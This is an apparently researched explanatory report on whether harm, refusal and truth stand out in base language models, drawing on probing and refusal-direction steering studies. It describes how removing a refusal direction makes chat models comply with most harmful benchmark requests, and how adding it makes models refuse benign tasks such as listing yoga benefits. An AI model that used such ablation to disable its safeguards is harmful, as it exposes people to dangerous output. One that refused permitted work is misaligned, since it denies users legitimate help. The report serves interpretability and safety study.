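# Are harmfulness, refusal and truthfulness more salient than task capabilities in base language models? The evidence

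## What it means for a concept to be salient in a base model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Developers first train the network on a vast body of writing, which produces a *base model*. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. To build an assistant, developers train the base model further to follow instructions and to decline some requests. The result is a *chat model*, or instruct model.

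A base model's training text is full of crimes, warnings, lies, corrections and polite refusals. Some safety researchers therefore hope that concepts such as harm and truth already stand out in the model before any safety training. This report examines the stronger claim that harmfulness, refusal and truthfulness are more *salient* in base models than skills such as arithmetic or coding, and so salient that even poor labels can elicit them.

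Salience matters because the labels used to train models can be unreliable. People mark a model's answers as good or bad, and training pushes the model towards the good ones, which works only while people can tell the two apart. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, far more than a reviewer could reliably judge safe or dangerous. Labels with many errors are called *weak labels*. To study them today, Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the fallible human and trained a much larger base model on its labels. They hypothesised that weak labels would be enough to elicit a concept already salient in the larger model.

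If that holds for harm and truth, imperfect human labels may be enough to get sound judgements from models more capable than the labellers. If skills are easier to elicit than safety traits, training on flawed labels could produce systems that write excellent code but judge harm about as badly as their labellers did.

### Reading a concept from activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, usually thousands long, for each token. This list is an *activation*, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A *direction* is a vector in that space. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts along directions, so that activations for harmful texts, for example, lie further along some direction than activations for harmless ones.

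The simplest way to find such a line is the *difference in means*. Take n⁺ texts that have the property and n⁻ texts that lack it, record the activation x of each at the same layer and token position, average within each group and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ = (1/n⁺) Σ x over the texts with the property, and μ⁻ = (1/n⁻) Σ x over those without it.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) computes candidate directions this way from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) does the same with true and false statements. To classify a new activation x from the same kind of data, it uses the direction θ to compute the score θᵀΣ⁻¹x instead of θᵀx, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations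 vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

Either score makes a *probe*, a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. Researchers also commonly train probes with logistic regression. They often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. In *steering*, the experimenter instead changes the activations, by adding a direction or removing their component along it, and observes the effect on the output.

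### Decodable, used, salient

A concept is *decodable* if a probe trained on labels can read it from a model's activations. This is a low bar, since a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn almost any task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and training probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network did about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, which it could only learn by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

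High probe accuracy can still mislead. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), neural-network probes for the colour of an object put the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models, but a control probe matched or beat every score. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by learning only the list of colours.

A model may not use a concept that a probe can decode from its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in BERT, a language model that fills in blanked-out words, by removing every direction along which a linear probe could find a given property and then measuring word prediction. A probe could tell where a phrase begins with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing fine-grained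 part of speech, which a probe could decode with 89.5% accuracy, cut word prediction from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt word prediction. Six is a small sample, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in layers before the one that was edited, but the phrase result alone is enough to show that we can't infer that a model relies on a property just because a probe can decode it.

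During a base model's training, how well a probe detects a concept can also diverge from how sensitive the model's predictions are to it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two Pythia base models through 19 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the prediction error's sensitivity fell on a concept's directions, beyond a control. Probe scores usually rose throughout training, but for part of speech the sensitivity peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000 and then settled at a lower level.

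As a working definition, this report calls a concept *salient* if it is so prominent in a model that little or poor supervision is enough to bring it out. Marks and Tegmark call a feature salient if the model's activations have large variance along its direction. Burns and colleagues suggest that a linear probe's accuracy might serve as one measure of salience, and they list a good definition of the term among the open problems.

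A model can be fully competent at computing a feature that is barely visible in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report an easy feature of a 32-bit string, the value of one bit, and a hard one, whether four other bits add up to an odd number. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the activations. A plot of the two directions of greatest variance showed two clean clusters sorted by the easy feature, with hardly a trace of the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

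### An invented example

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Along the first, texts with some concept centre on +0.5 and an equal number of texts without it centre on −0.5, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 around each centre. A probe with its threshold at zero misclassifies about 0.6% of texts, and its AUROC is above 0.999. The second dimension varies with something irrelevant, such as text length, and has a variance of 100. The first has a variance of only 0.29 (0.25 from the gap between the classes and 0.04 from noise), which is under 0.3% of the total. A method that picks the direction of greatest variance without using labels will therefore find text length and miss the concept.

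Labels may not be enough to find the concept. With 100 labelled texts per class, the two averages will typically differ by chance by about 1.4 units along the length dimension (10 × √(2/100)), which is more than the 1 unit that separates them along the concept dimension. The plain difference in means then points mostly along length, and a probe in that direction has an AUROC of about 0.52. The covariance correction fixes this in the toy example because it divides the length dimension by 100 and the concept dimension by 0.04. With thousands of dimensions, however, estimating the covariance well requires many more examples.

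If a labeller gets 80% of the texts right and labels the other 20% by length alone, calling the long ones positive, about 90% of the labels are still correct, because length gives the right label about half the time. But if lengths follow a bell curve, the averages of the two labelled groups are now 0.8 units apart along the concept and about 3.2 along length. More labels from the same person would not change this. If the concept had the larger variation and length the smaller, the same mistakes would do almost no harm. This tolerance of labelling mistakes is the appeal of the claim that safety traits are more salient than task capabilities.

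### Ways to measure salience

Researchers have used at least five measures of salience, and these can give different results. The concept in the example above easily passes the first but fails the third outright.

- Probe accuracy above a control. This is selectivity, or something like it. It guards against memorising, but it mostly measures decodability, and it cannot rank two concepts that both score near 100%.

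- The number of labels a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this into a quantity in bits. They train a probe on 0.1% of the data, count the bits it needs to encode the labels of the next block, retrain on 0.2%, and so on to the end. A strong regularity shows early and keeps the total short. On ELMo's lowest layer, probe accuracy was actually higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), while the code for the random tags was much longer, 302 kilobits against 173. This measure comes closest to the "little supervision" half of the definition.

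- Prominence without labels. The experimenter runs a method such as clustering on unlabelled activations and checks which feature it has found. The answer depends on what else varies in the data. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, such methods tended to pick up the stray word over the reviewer's verdict.

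- The effect of steering. A large effect is good evidence that a direction can drive behaviour. It is weaker evidence of salience, since a hard enough push can move activations to places that ordinary text never takes them.

- Recovery from weak labels, which tests the "poor supervision" half directly.

For the last of these, Burns and colleagues define the *performance gap recovered*. It uses three accuracies: the weak supervisor's, that of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels (the student), and that of the same strong model trained on correct labels (the ceiling).

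PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

With a weak supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor's accuracy gets 0. PGR is sensitive to noise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

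There is some reason to expect the label-count and weak-label measures to correlate. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a 2021 result by Lovering and colleagues, who found that two things predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model: how easily a probe can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain.

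### Three traits of different kinds

The claim usually groups harmfulness, refusal and truthfulness together, but they are different kinds of concepts. Harmfulness is a property of a text or of the request it contains. A base model's training data includes plenty of harmful text, so it makes sense to ask whether the model's activations separate harmful text from harmless text.

Arditi and colleagues score refusal from the model's output, by checking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A base model has not been trained to refuse, so "refusal is salient in the base model" could mean that the model represents other people's refusals when they occur in text, that it tends to continue a harmful request with a refusal, or that adding some direction to its activations would produce refusals. Arditi and colleagues' method also shows how easily refusal can be confused with harmfulness,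 because they compute candidate refusal directions from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and only then choose among them by their effect on refusing.

Whether a statement is true depends on the world, so a model can track truth only where it has knowledge, and a probe can recover only what the model has learned. Marks and Tegmark therefore use simple statements that their models very likely understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Success on these statements doesn't show whether a probe would work on a disputed medical claim or a theorem too hard for the model.

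### What a fair comparison needs

We can only say that harmfulness is more salient than arithmetic if we test both in the same model, with the same measure and the same number of labels. We can't rank the two by comparing a harmfulness probe trained on 5,000 labels in one model with an arithmetic probe trained on 200 labels in another.

Researchers also have to turn a skill such as coding or arithmetic into a yes-or-no question before they can probe for it. They usually ask whether an answer is correct. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, for example, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a model classify worked solutions to school maths problems as right or wrong. But "this solution is correct" is itself a claim about truth, so comparing truthfulness with arithmetic in this way is partly a comparison of truth judgments on easier and harder material.

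The remaining condition, difficulty, is probably the easiest to violate. Vocabulary alone is enough to separate instructions for a crime from a question about the benefits of yoga, whereas checking a long multiplication takes real computation. If the harm probe does better, it may be because its dataset is easier. This problem is worse because Lampinen and colleagues found that simple features took up more variance than complex ones even when the network had mastered both. Blatant harm might therefore be salient in a base model because it is simple to detect. Its salience would then provide little evidence about subtle harm, where the human labels are likely to be weakest.

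## Steering experiments on refusal, in chat models and in base models

The idea that safety traits lie along simple directions owes much to Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses. This held in all 13 open chat models they tested, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Base models are a harder case because nobody has deliberately trained them to refuse. Researchers have since looked for the same direction in base models and have disagreed about how much of the refusal mechanism exists before safety training.

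### One direction in 13 chat models

A chat model receives each instruction inside a template, which includes a few fixed tokens that mark where the request ends and the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations at the tokens that follow the instruction. At each layer and token position, they took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate directions. They tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and kept the one that did most to stop refusals when removed and to cause them when added, while changing the model's other output little.

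Arditi and colleagues first tested whether the direction causes refusal by removing it, so that harmful and harmless requests no longer differed along it. They used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. A reply can avoid those phrases and still be harmless, so they also had a separate classifier judge the content. The share it rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

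In the second test, adding the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions made them refuse those too. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous, and to list verbs in the present continuous because doing so would be "illegal and unethical".

Removing the refusal direction had little effect on most other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 70B scored 90.8% without the direction and 91.2% with it, although Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1% to 41.8%. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA has questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, where refusal training may well change a model's answers, so the drop doesn't show that the direction also represents truth.

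With the direction removed, Llama 3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when told to, which is some evidence that removing the direction does more than block certain words. But it's unclear what the direction represents. Gemma's excuses about danger and illegality are what we would expect if adding the direction made the model treat a harmless request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues accept that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and later work separates harmfulness from refusal.

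### Looking for the direction in base models

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues tested whether safety training creates the refusal direction or whether it already exists in the base model. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and the corresponding base models, and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction (1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular). The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, and this pattern was much the same in the base and chat models. They concluded that the representation exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

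The appendix result is a correlation, since the base models were not steered. A base model that separates harmful from harmless text along roughly the same direction would give the same result even if it had no tendency to refuse. The appendix is therefore decent evidence that something like harmfulness carries over from base to chat model, but weak evidence about refusal.

Base models refuse some harmful requests when the prompt sets up a dialogue between a user and an assistant, although Arditi and colleagues also wrote that base models do not refuse such requests. The base model then predicts what an assistant would write next, and a refusal is a plausible continuation. In a 2024 experiment, three base models prompted this way (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused on average 48% of the 100 JailbreakBench instructions and 3% of harmless requests. Their chat versions refused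 90% and 3%. The 48% may be an undercount because it includes only replies that open with a common refusal phrase. The gap between 48% and 3% matters more than the level because it shows that these refusals depend on the request.

The refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests after a bare user-and-assistant prompt. When the prompt first described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused all of them, though often by saying it was unable to do the task. If that prompt also made Pythia claim to be unable to do harmless tasks, the 100% refusal rate would be weak evidence that the model was responding to harm.

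The same 2024 experiment included steering with directions derived from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using either the base model or the chat model. Adding either kind of direction to the base models raised refusals of harmful requests above 88% and also caused refusals of harmless requests. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, removing the direction almost eliminated refusals. This is much stronger evidence than the appendix result because it shows that these two base models use the direction when they refuse.

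LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. It refused about half of the harmful requests, and removing the direction did not stop these refusals. They were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna 7B, were long and moralising. Adding the direction from LLaMA 1's own activations often made the model claim that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. Removing Vicuna's own direction worked as in other chat models, but removing LLaMA 1's direction from Vicuna did not.

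### Did the refusals come from chatbot text?

One objection is that newer base models learned to refuse from chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its replies, including refusals, soon spread across the web, so the training data of any base model trained on later web text may include many of them.

Developers have also changed the training text on purpose. The Qwen team reports that Qwen2's pretraining data included text written by earlier Qwen models and some instruction-following examples. The same may be true of Qwen 1.5, whose training data are not public. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content, which could have removed examples of people complying with harmful requests while leaving the refusals in. Qwen2 and Gemma 2 are still base models in the sense that they learned only by predicting text, but that text differed from an ordinary sample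 of human writing.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found some evidence of this in the models' activations. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of six base models. These networks approximate an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. They then measured how well the same dictionaries could reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. Switching from base models on web text to chat models on conversations generally left about 7 to 8% more of the variance unexplained. For the Qwen 2.5 models there was hardly any increase, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

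Refusals by LLaMA 1 and Pythia partly answer the objection. LLaMA 1's web data predate ChatGPT, and Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020. Both models refused some harmful requests, so base models can learn to refuse without chatbot transcripts. This isn't very surprising, since people online often write that they are sorry but cannot help, or that they don't know how.

However, the objection still counts against the claim that base models already contain the chat model's refusal *mechanism*. Removal worked in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which both came after ChatGPT, and failed in LLaMA 1, which had no ChatGPT transcripts to learn from. Three models are too few to show that the date is the reason. LLaMA 1 7B is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, which could explain some of the difference.

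A cleaner test would change only the pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) comes fairly close by comparing base models pretrained with and without safety reflections, which are short passages of commentary on safety. On a test designed to elicit harmful completions, the ordinary base model produced them 9.89% of the time, compared with 2.92% for the model trained with reflections and 1.01% for a variant of the method, all before any fine-tuning. Pretraining text alone can therefore instil safety behaviour. This makes the contamination explanation credible, but it doesn't show that chatbot transcripts had this effect on Qwen or Gemma.

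Not every recent base model has a working refusal direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) followed OLMo 2 1B through its training stages. The base model refused little, and removing its candidate direction had a negligible effect. The model had a direction that controls refusal by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on example replies. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B has half as many parameters and does have a working direction, so small size alone can't explain why the OLMo base model lacked one. I think a difference in training data is the likelier explanation, but nobody has isolated it.

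### Moving the base direction into a chat model

If safety training mostly amplifies a mechanism that the base model already has, the base model's direction should also control the chat model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They extracted directions from the base model, from Meta's instruct version, and from Tulu 3 SFT, which another team had fine-tuned from the same base on example replies. Each direction came from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They tested on 100 new prompts of each kind, removing a direction for the harmful prompts and adding it for the harmless ones.

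| Model steered | Direction used | Harmful requests refused (removal) | Harmless requests refused (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 21% | 1% |
| Base | its own | 17% | 59% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | none | 99% | 1% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | its own | 79% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | base model's | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | none | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | its own | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Tulu 3 SFT's | 36% | 98% |
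| Instruct | base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from both fine-tuned models. When it was removed from the instruct model, the model still refused 95% of harmful requests, compared with 1% when the instruct model's own direction was removed. Adding the base model's direction made the instruct model refuse 8% of harmless requests, while adding its own made it refuse 100%. The truth directions in the same three models were very similar and transferred well, so the method can detect a direction that survives fine-tuning.

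But removing the base direction from the base model itself only reduced refusals from 21% to 17%. As with LLaMA 1, adding the direction to Llama 3.1 8B caused refusals, but the model's ordinary refusals depended little on it.

The results for two other models are mixed, although Du and colleagues count both as failures of transfer. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base model's direction from the chat model reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, it reduced them from 85% to 13%, which I would call a fairly successful transfer, since removing the chat model's own direction left 4%. Adding the Qwen base model's direction had a weaker effect. It raised the chat model's refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 27%, while adding the chat model's own direction raised them to 68%.

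### How both results can hold

For the most part, the 2024 experiment put chat directions into base models, whereas Du and colleagues put base directions into chat models. A base model in an assistant dialogue already has a fair chance of refusing, so modest steering could change whether it does. An instruct model was trained at length on when to comply and when to refuse, and may have acquired other mechanisms that the base direction does not affect. The Gemma 2 9B results fit this account well. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in the base model, while removing the base direction from the chat model left most refusals in place.

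Some of the disagreement is also geometry. Suppose that harmful requests shift a chat model's activations purely along its own refusal direction, and that the base direction has cosine similarity c with it. Removing the base direction leaves a fraction 1 − c² of that shift:

- with c = 0.3, 91% of the shift remains;
- with c = 0.5, 75% remains;
- with c = 0.9, 19% remains.

Removing one direction therefore removes the effect of another only when the two are very similar. This is a simplification, since real activations shift in many directions at once, but it shows why a removal test can show almost no sign of a moderate similarity between two directions.

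The same geometry makes the low cosine similarity compatible with the appendix of Arditi and colleagues. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 1 unit along the chat model's refusal direction in both models, but in the base model they also differ by 3 units along an orthogonal direction, such as topic. The two models look the same along the chat direction alone. But the base model's difference in means points mostly along topic, so its cosine similarity with the chat direction is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. The base model here has the component that matters for refusal, but the difference in means, the simplest extraction method, mixes it with the larger topic component.

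Part of the low similarity may also come from taking the two directions at different token positions, since activations at different positions carry different information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction chosen for the base model came from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt, and the one for the instruct model came from the last token.

Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder study gives a more specific account of what safety training reuses. They trained a dictionary on the base model Gemma 2 2B and used it to find features that were more active on harmful than on harmless instructions, once with activations from the base model and once with activations from the chat model. The two lists of the top 64 features had only 5 in common.

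They then used each list of features to build the best approximation of the chat model's refusal direction, and steered the chat model with it. Removing the approximation built from features picked from chat activations reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the real refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When the features were picked from base activations, about 70% of replies stayed safe after the approximation was removed, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

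The base model's dictionary therefore already contained the features that make up refusal, but the base model did not activate them on harmful requests. Fine-tuning changed when they became active. The dictionary's size weakens the evidence that the base model already had these features, because 65,536 features could probably approximate a great many directions. Size does not as easily explain the contrast between the two lists, because both approximations had the same target and used the same dictionary. This result complicates claims about salience, because a concept can be available in the base model and still not stand out on the inputs where we would look for it.

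### One refusal direction or several?

Removing one direction may not always be enough to stop refusal. In the table above, Tulu 3 SFT still refused 79% of harmful requests after the best direction found for it was removed. The search may have missed the right direction, or refusal in this model may depend on more than one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They adjusted a direction step by step according to its effect on the model's replies, and penalised changes to replies to harmless requests. This method did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average than the difference in means, so part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw came from an imprecise direction.

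Wollschläger and colleagues also found *cones* of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone consists of every mixture, with non-negative weights, of a few mutually perpendicular directions, and every direction inside these cones controls refusal. Perpendicular directions can still affect one another because later layers mix them, so the researchers also searched for directions that stay unaffected when an experimenter intervenes on the others, and found several.

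If refusal depends on a threshold, removing one direction can stop refusals even when several independent ones exist. Suppose a model refuses when three signals add up to more than 2.5, and a harmful request normally sets each signal to 1. Removing any one signal lowers the total to 2 and stops the refusal, while adding 3 units of any one to a harmless request causes a refusal. On this reading, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that is enough to control refusal, and would be wrong only if they meant that no other direction can.

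The way developers write refusals may also partly explain why refusal fits a single direction so neatly. Labunets worked out that when the example reply is a refusal, a training step pushes the last-layer activation along w − Wp, where w is the output vector of the refusal's first token and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If nearly every refusal starts with the same token, w is the same each time, so the pushes point in similar directions.

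Labunets quantifies this with the *stable rank*, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors effectively fills. For the first-token targets alone, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals begin identically and 10 if ten openings are equally common. In controlled fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B Instruct, when refusals had more varied openings, they depended less on a single direction. People on the web refuse in many different words, so perhaps we shouldn't expect a base model trained on their text to have a single refusal direction.

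Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. The categories included hate speech and help with crimes, but also incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a human body. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

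When Joad and colleagues added these directions, the effects were nonetheless much alike. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful test prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones. The style of the refusals differed. The direction from incomplete questions produced curt expressions of confusion, while one from a general safety dataset produced warnings about illegality or harm. There were exceptions in the other two models. For instance, the direction from incomplete questions had almost no effect on Qwen 7B's refusal rate at the strength they used.

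Removing the directions revealed larger differences between them than adding them did. On a pool of harmful prompts that Gemma 2 9B normally refuses, removing a single category's direction turned between 0% and 14% of refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories turned 81%. The formula above suggests why addition transfers better. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of two units along one direction is also a push of one unit along the other, so a strong enough push along either also gives a large enough push along the other. Removing one direction, however, still leaves three quarters of a shift along the other. The result for the safety direction is still puzzling. Removing it turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on the mixed pool into answers, but Joad and colleagues also report that removing it made safety refusals collapse in a different test.

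Categories also differ in topic and wording, which could make their directions less similar. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* with 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt calls for a refusal because the model can't know the answer, such as a request for a fictional person's phone number. Another calls for a refusal on safety or privacy grounds, such as the same request about a real person. The other two are close variants that a model should answer. They kept only the sets on which all six of their chat models behaved as intended, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out borderline cases.

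When topic and format were matched, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals were more alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A probe trained on safety refusals was right on 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts, not much better than guessing. The signals specific to each kind of refusal became strong only in the last layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model computes the decision to refuse first and the reason for it afterwards.

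This may help to explain why LLaMA 1's direction failed to control Vicuna's refusals. If the refusals LLaMA 1 learned from web text were mainly of the "I don't know how" kind, its direction would be closer to one for knowledge refusals, and in chat models those directions transfer poorly to safety refusals. This is only an analogy, because Son and colleagues studied no base models.

### Comparing refusal with skills

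If removing a direction stops a model from refusing, the model uses that direction to refuse. This doesn't show that refusal is more salient than a skill, because steering changes many other behaviours too. Arditi and colleagues list sentiment, humour, language and topic among the concepts that earlier researchers had linked to directions. Galichin and colleagues cite a 2025 finding about a behaviour closer to a skill. Ward and colleagues found that a direction in base models induces backtracking, or stopping to reconsider a line of reasoning, which helps with mathematics. Training for reasoning then amplifies it, so the finding is similar to the one about refusal.

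Refusal is also unusually well suited to steering. A model can refuse any request with the same few words, so applying the same intervention every time can be enough. That won't make a model multiply correctly, because each problem needs a different answer. If steering works better for refusal than for arithmetic, this difference may be the reason. The size of the effect also depends on the steering strength, which Joad and colleagues chose separately for each model, from 2.5 for Llama 3 8B to 100 for Gemma 2 9B.

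These experiments also don't test poor supervision. The directions came from only 32 to 128 examples per class, but the labels were meant to be correct and most of the examples were obvious cases. In several experiments, the researchers also picked the best layer and token position by checking the effect on refusals. A fair test of salience would extract directions for refusal and for a skill such as backtracking from the same base model, with equal numbers of labels, and then introduce the same errors into both sets of labels.

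## Evidence that harmfulness and refusal are encoded separately

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. Its experiments tested whether adding the refusal direction to a chat model makes it treat a harmless request as dangerous or only makes it more likely to refuse.

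### Two token positions and four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. The model has read the whole instruction either way, so it seems to compute part of its refusal at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template.

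Ordinary prompts can't separate harm from refusal at either position, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The exceptions are more informative. Zhao and colleagues sorted plain instructions into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. The first two groups served as reference clusters. For each misfit prompt from the other two, they measured which cluster its activation x was closer to, for instance with the score

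s = cos(x, μ of refused harmful) − cos(x, μ of accepted harmless),

where μ is the centre of a cluster. A positive score puts the prompt closer to the refused harmful cluster.

At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to the cluster of refused harmful instructions, and harmless instructions that it refused were closer to the cluster of accepted harmless ones. These two kinds of instruction therefore grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped instead by whether the model went on to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the instruction. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds grouped by harmfulness in every model.

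Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these requests did not fall among those for harmful requests. They should have if activations at this position tracked only alarming vocabulary, so the result weakly supports the view that they track harm itself.

Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the clusters. The activation at the end of the prompt might also represent harmfulness, and the model might misclassify some requests. If it classified a harmful request as harmless, it would accept the request, and the activation would fall in the cluster of accepted harmless requests. An intervention is needed to rule out this explanation.

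### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the instruction. Adding it to harmless instructions made all three of their models refuse them, just as adding the refusal direction did. Counting refusals therefore can't distinguish the two directions, so the researchers needed a task in which "this is harmful" and "I refuse" call for different replies.

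In their reply inversion test, they put each request inside a question: could this user prompt cause harm? The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that considers the request harmful should now reply with a word of agreement, while "No", which sounds like a refusal, means that the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

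| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Across the harmless prompts, steering along the harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

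The bomb example is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that a bomb could not cause harm. If the direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The direction seems to make words of refusal more likely, whatever they mean in context.

This test is better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. A direction that only promoted words of refusal could not have produced "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must do something else. But the refusal direction could still carry some information about harm. Adding it might make a cake seem slightly more dangerous to the model and also make the word "No" much more likely, and the model would still answer "No".

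### Does "No" count as a refusal?

A reader commenting on Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post asked what "refusal rate" meant in the inversion test. In the earlier steering experiments it was the share of replies with a stock phrase such as "Sorry", but here it appeared to be the share of "No" answers. The reader argued that a model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than refused to. On this view, the refusal direction had failed to cause a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

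The authors confirmed that the figure was the "No" rate and explained that they had forced a choice between two words so that the two directions would lead to opposite results. They said that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to bring out words of refusal, and that this may be shallower than a real decision to decline. When the reader asked what would happen without the forced choice, the authors said they expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No".

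The exchange does not undermine the main result, because the harmfulness direction still changed the answer in a way that the refusal direction did not. But it makes the refusal direction look less like a concept of refusing and more like a push towards certain words.

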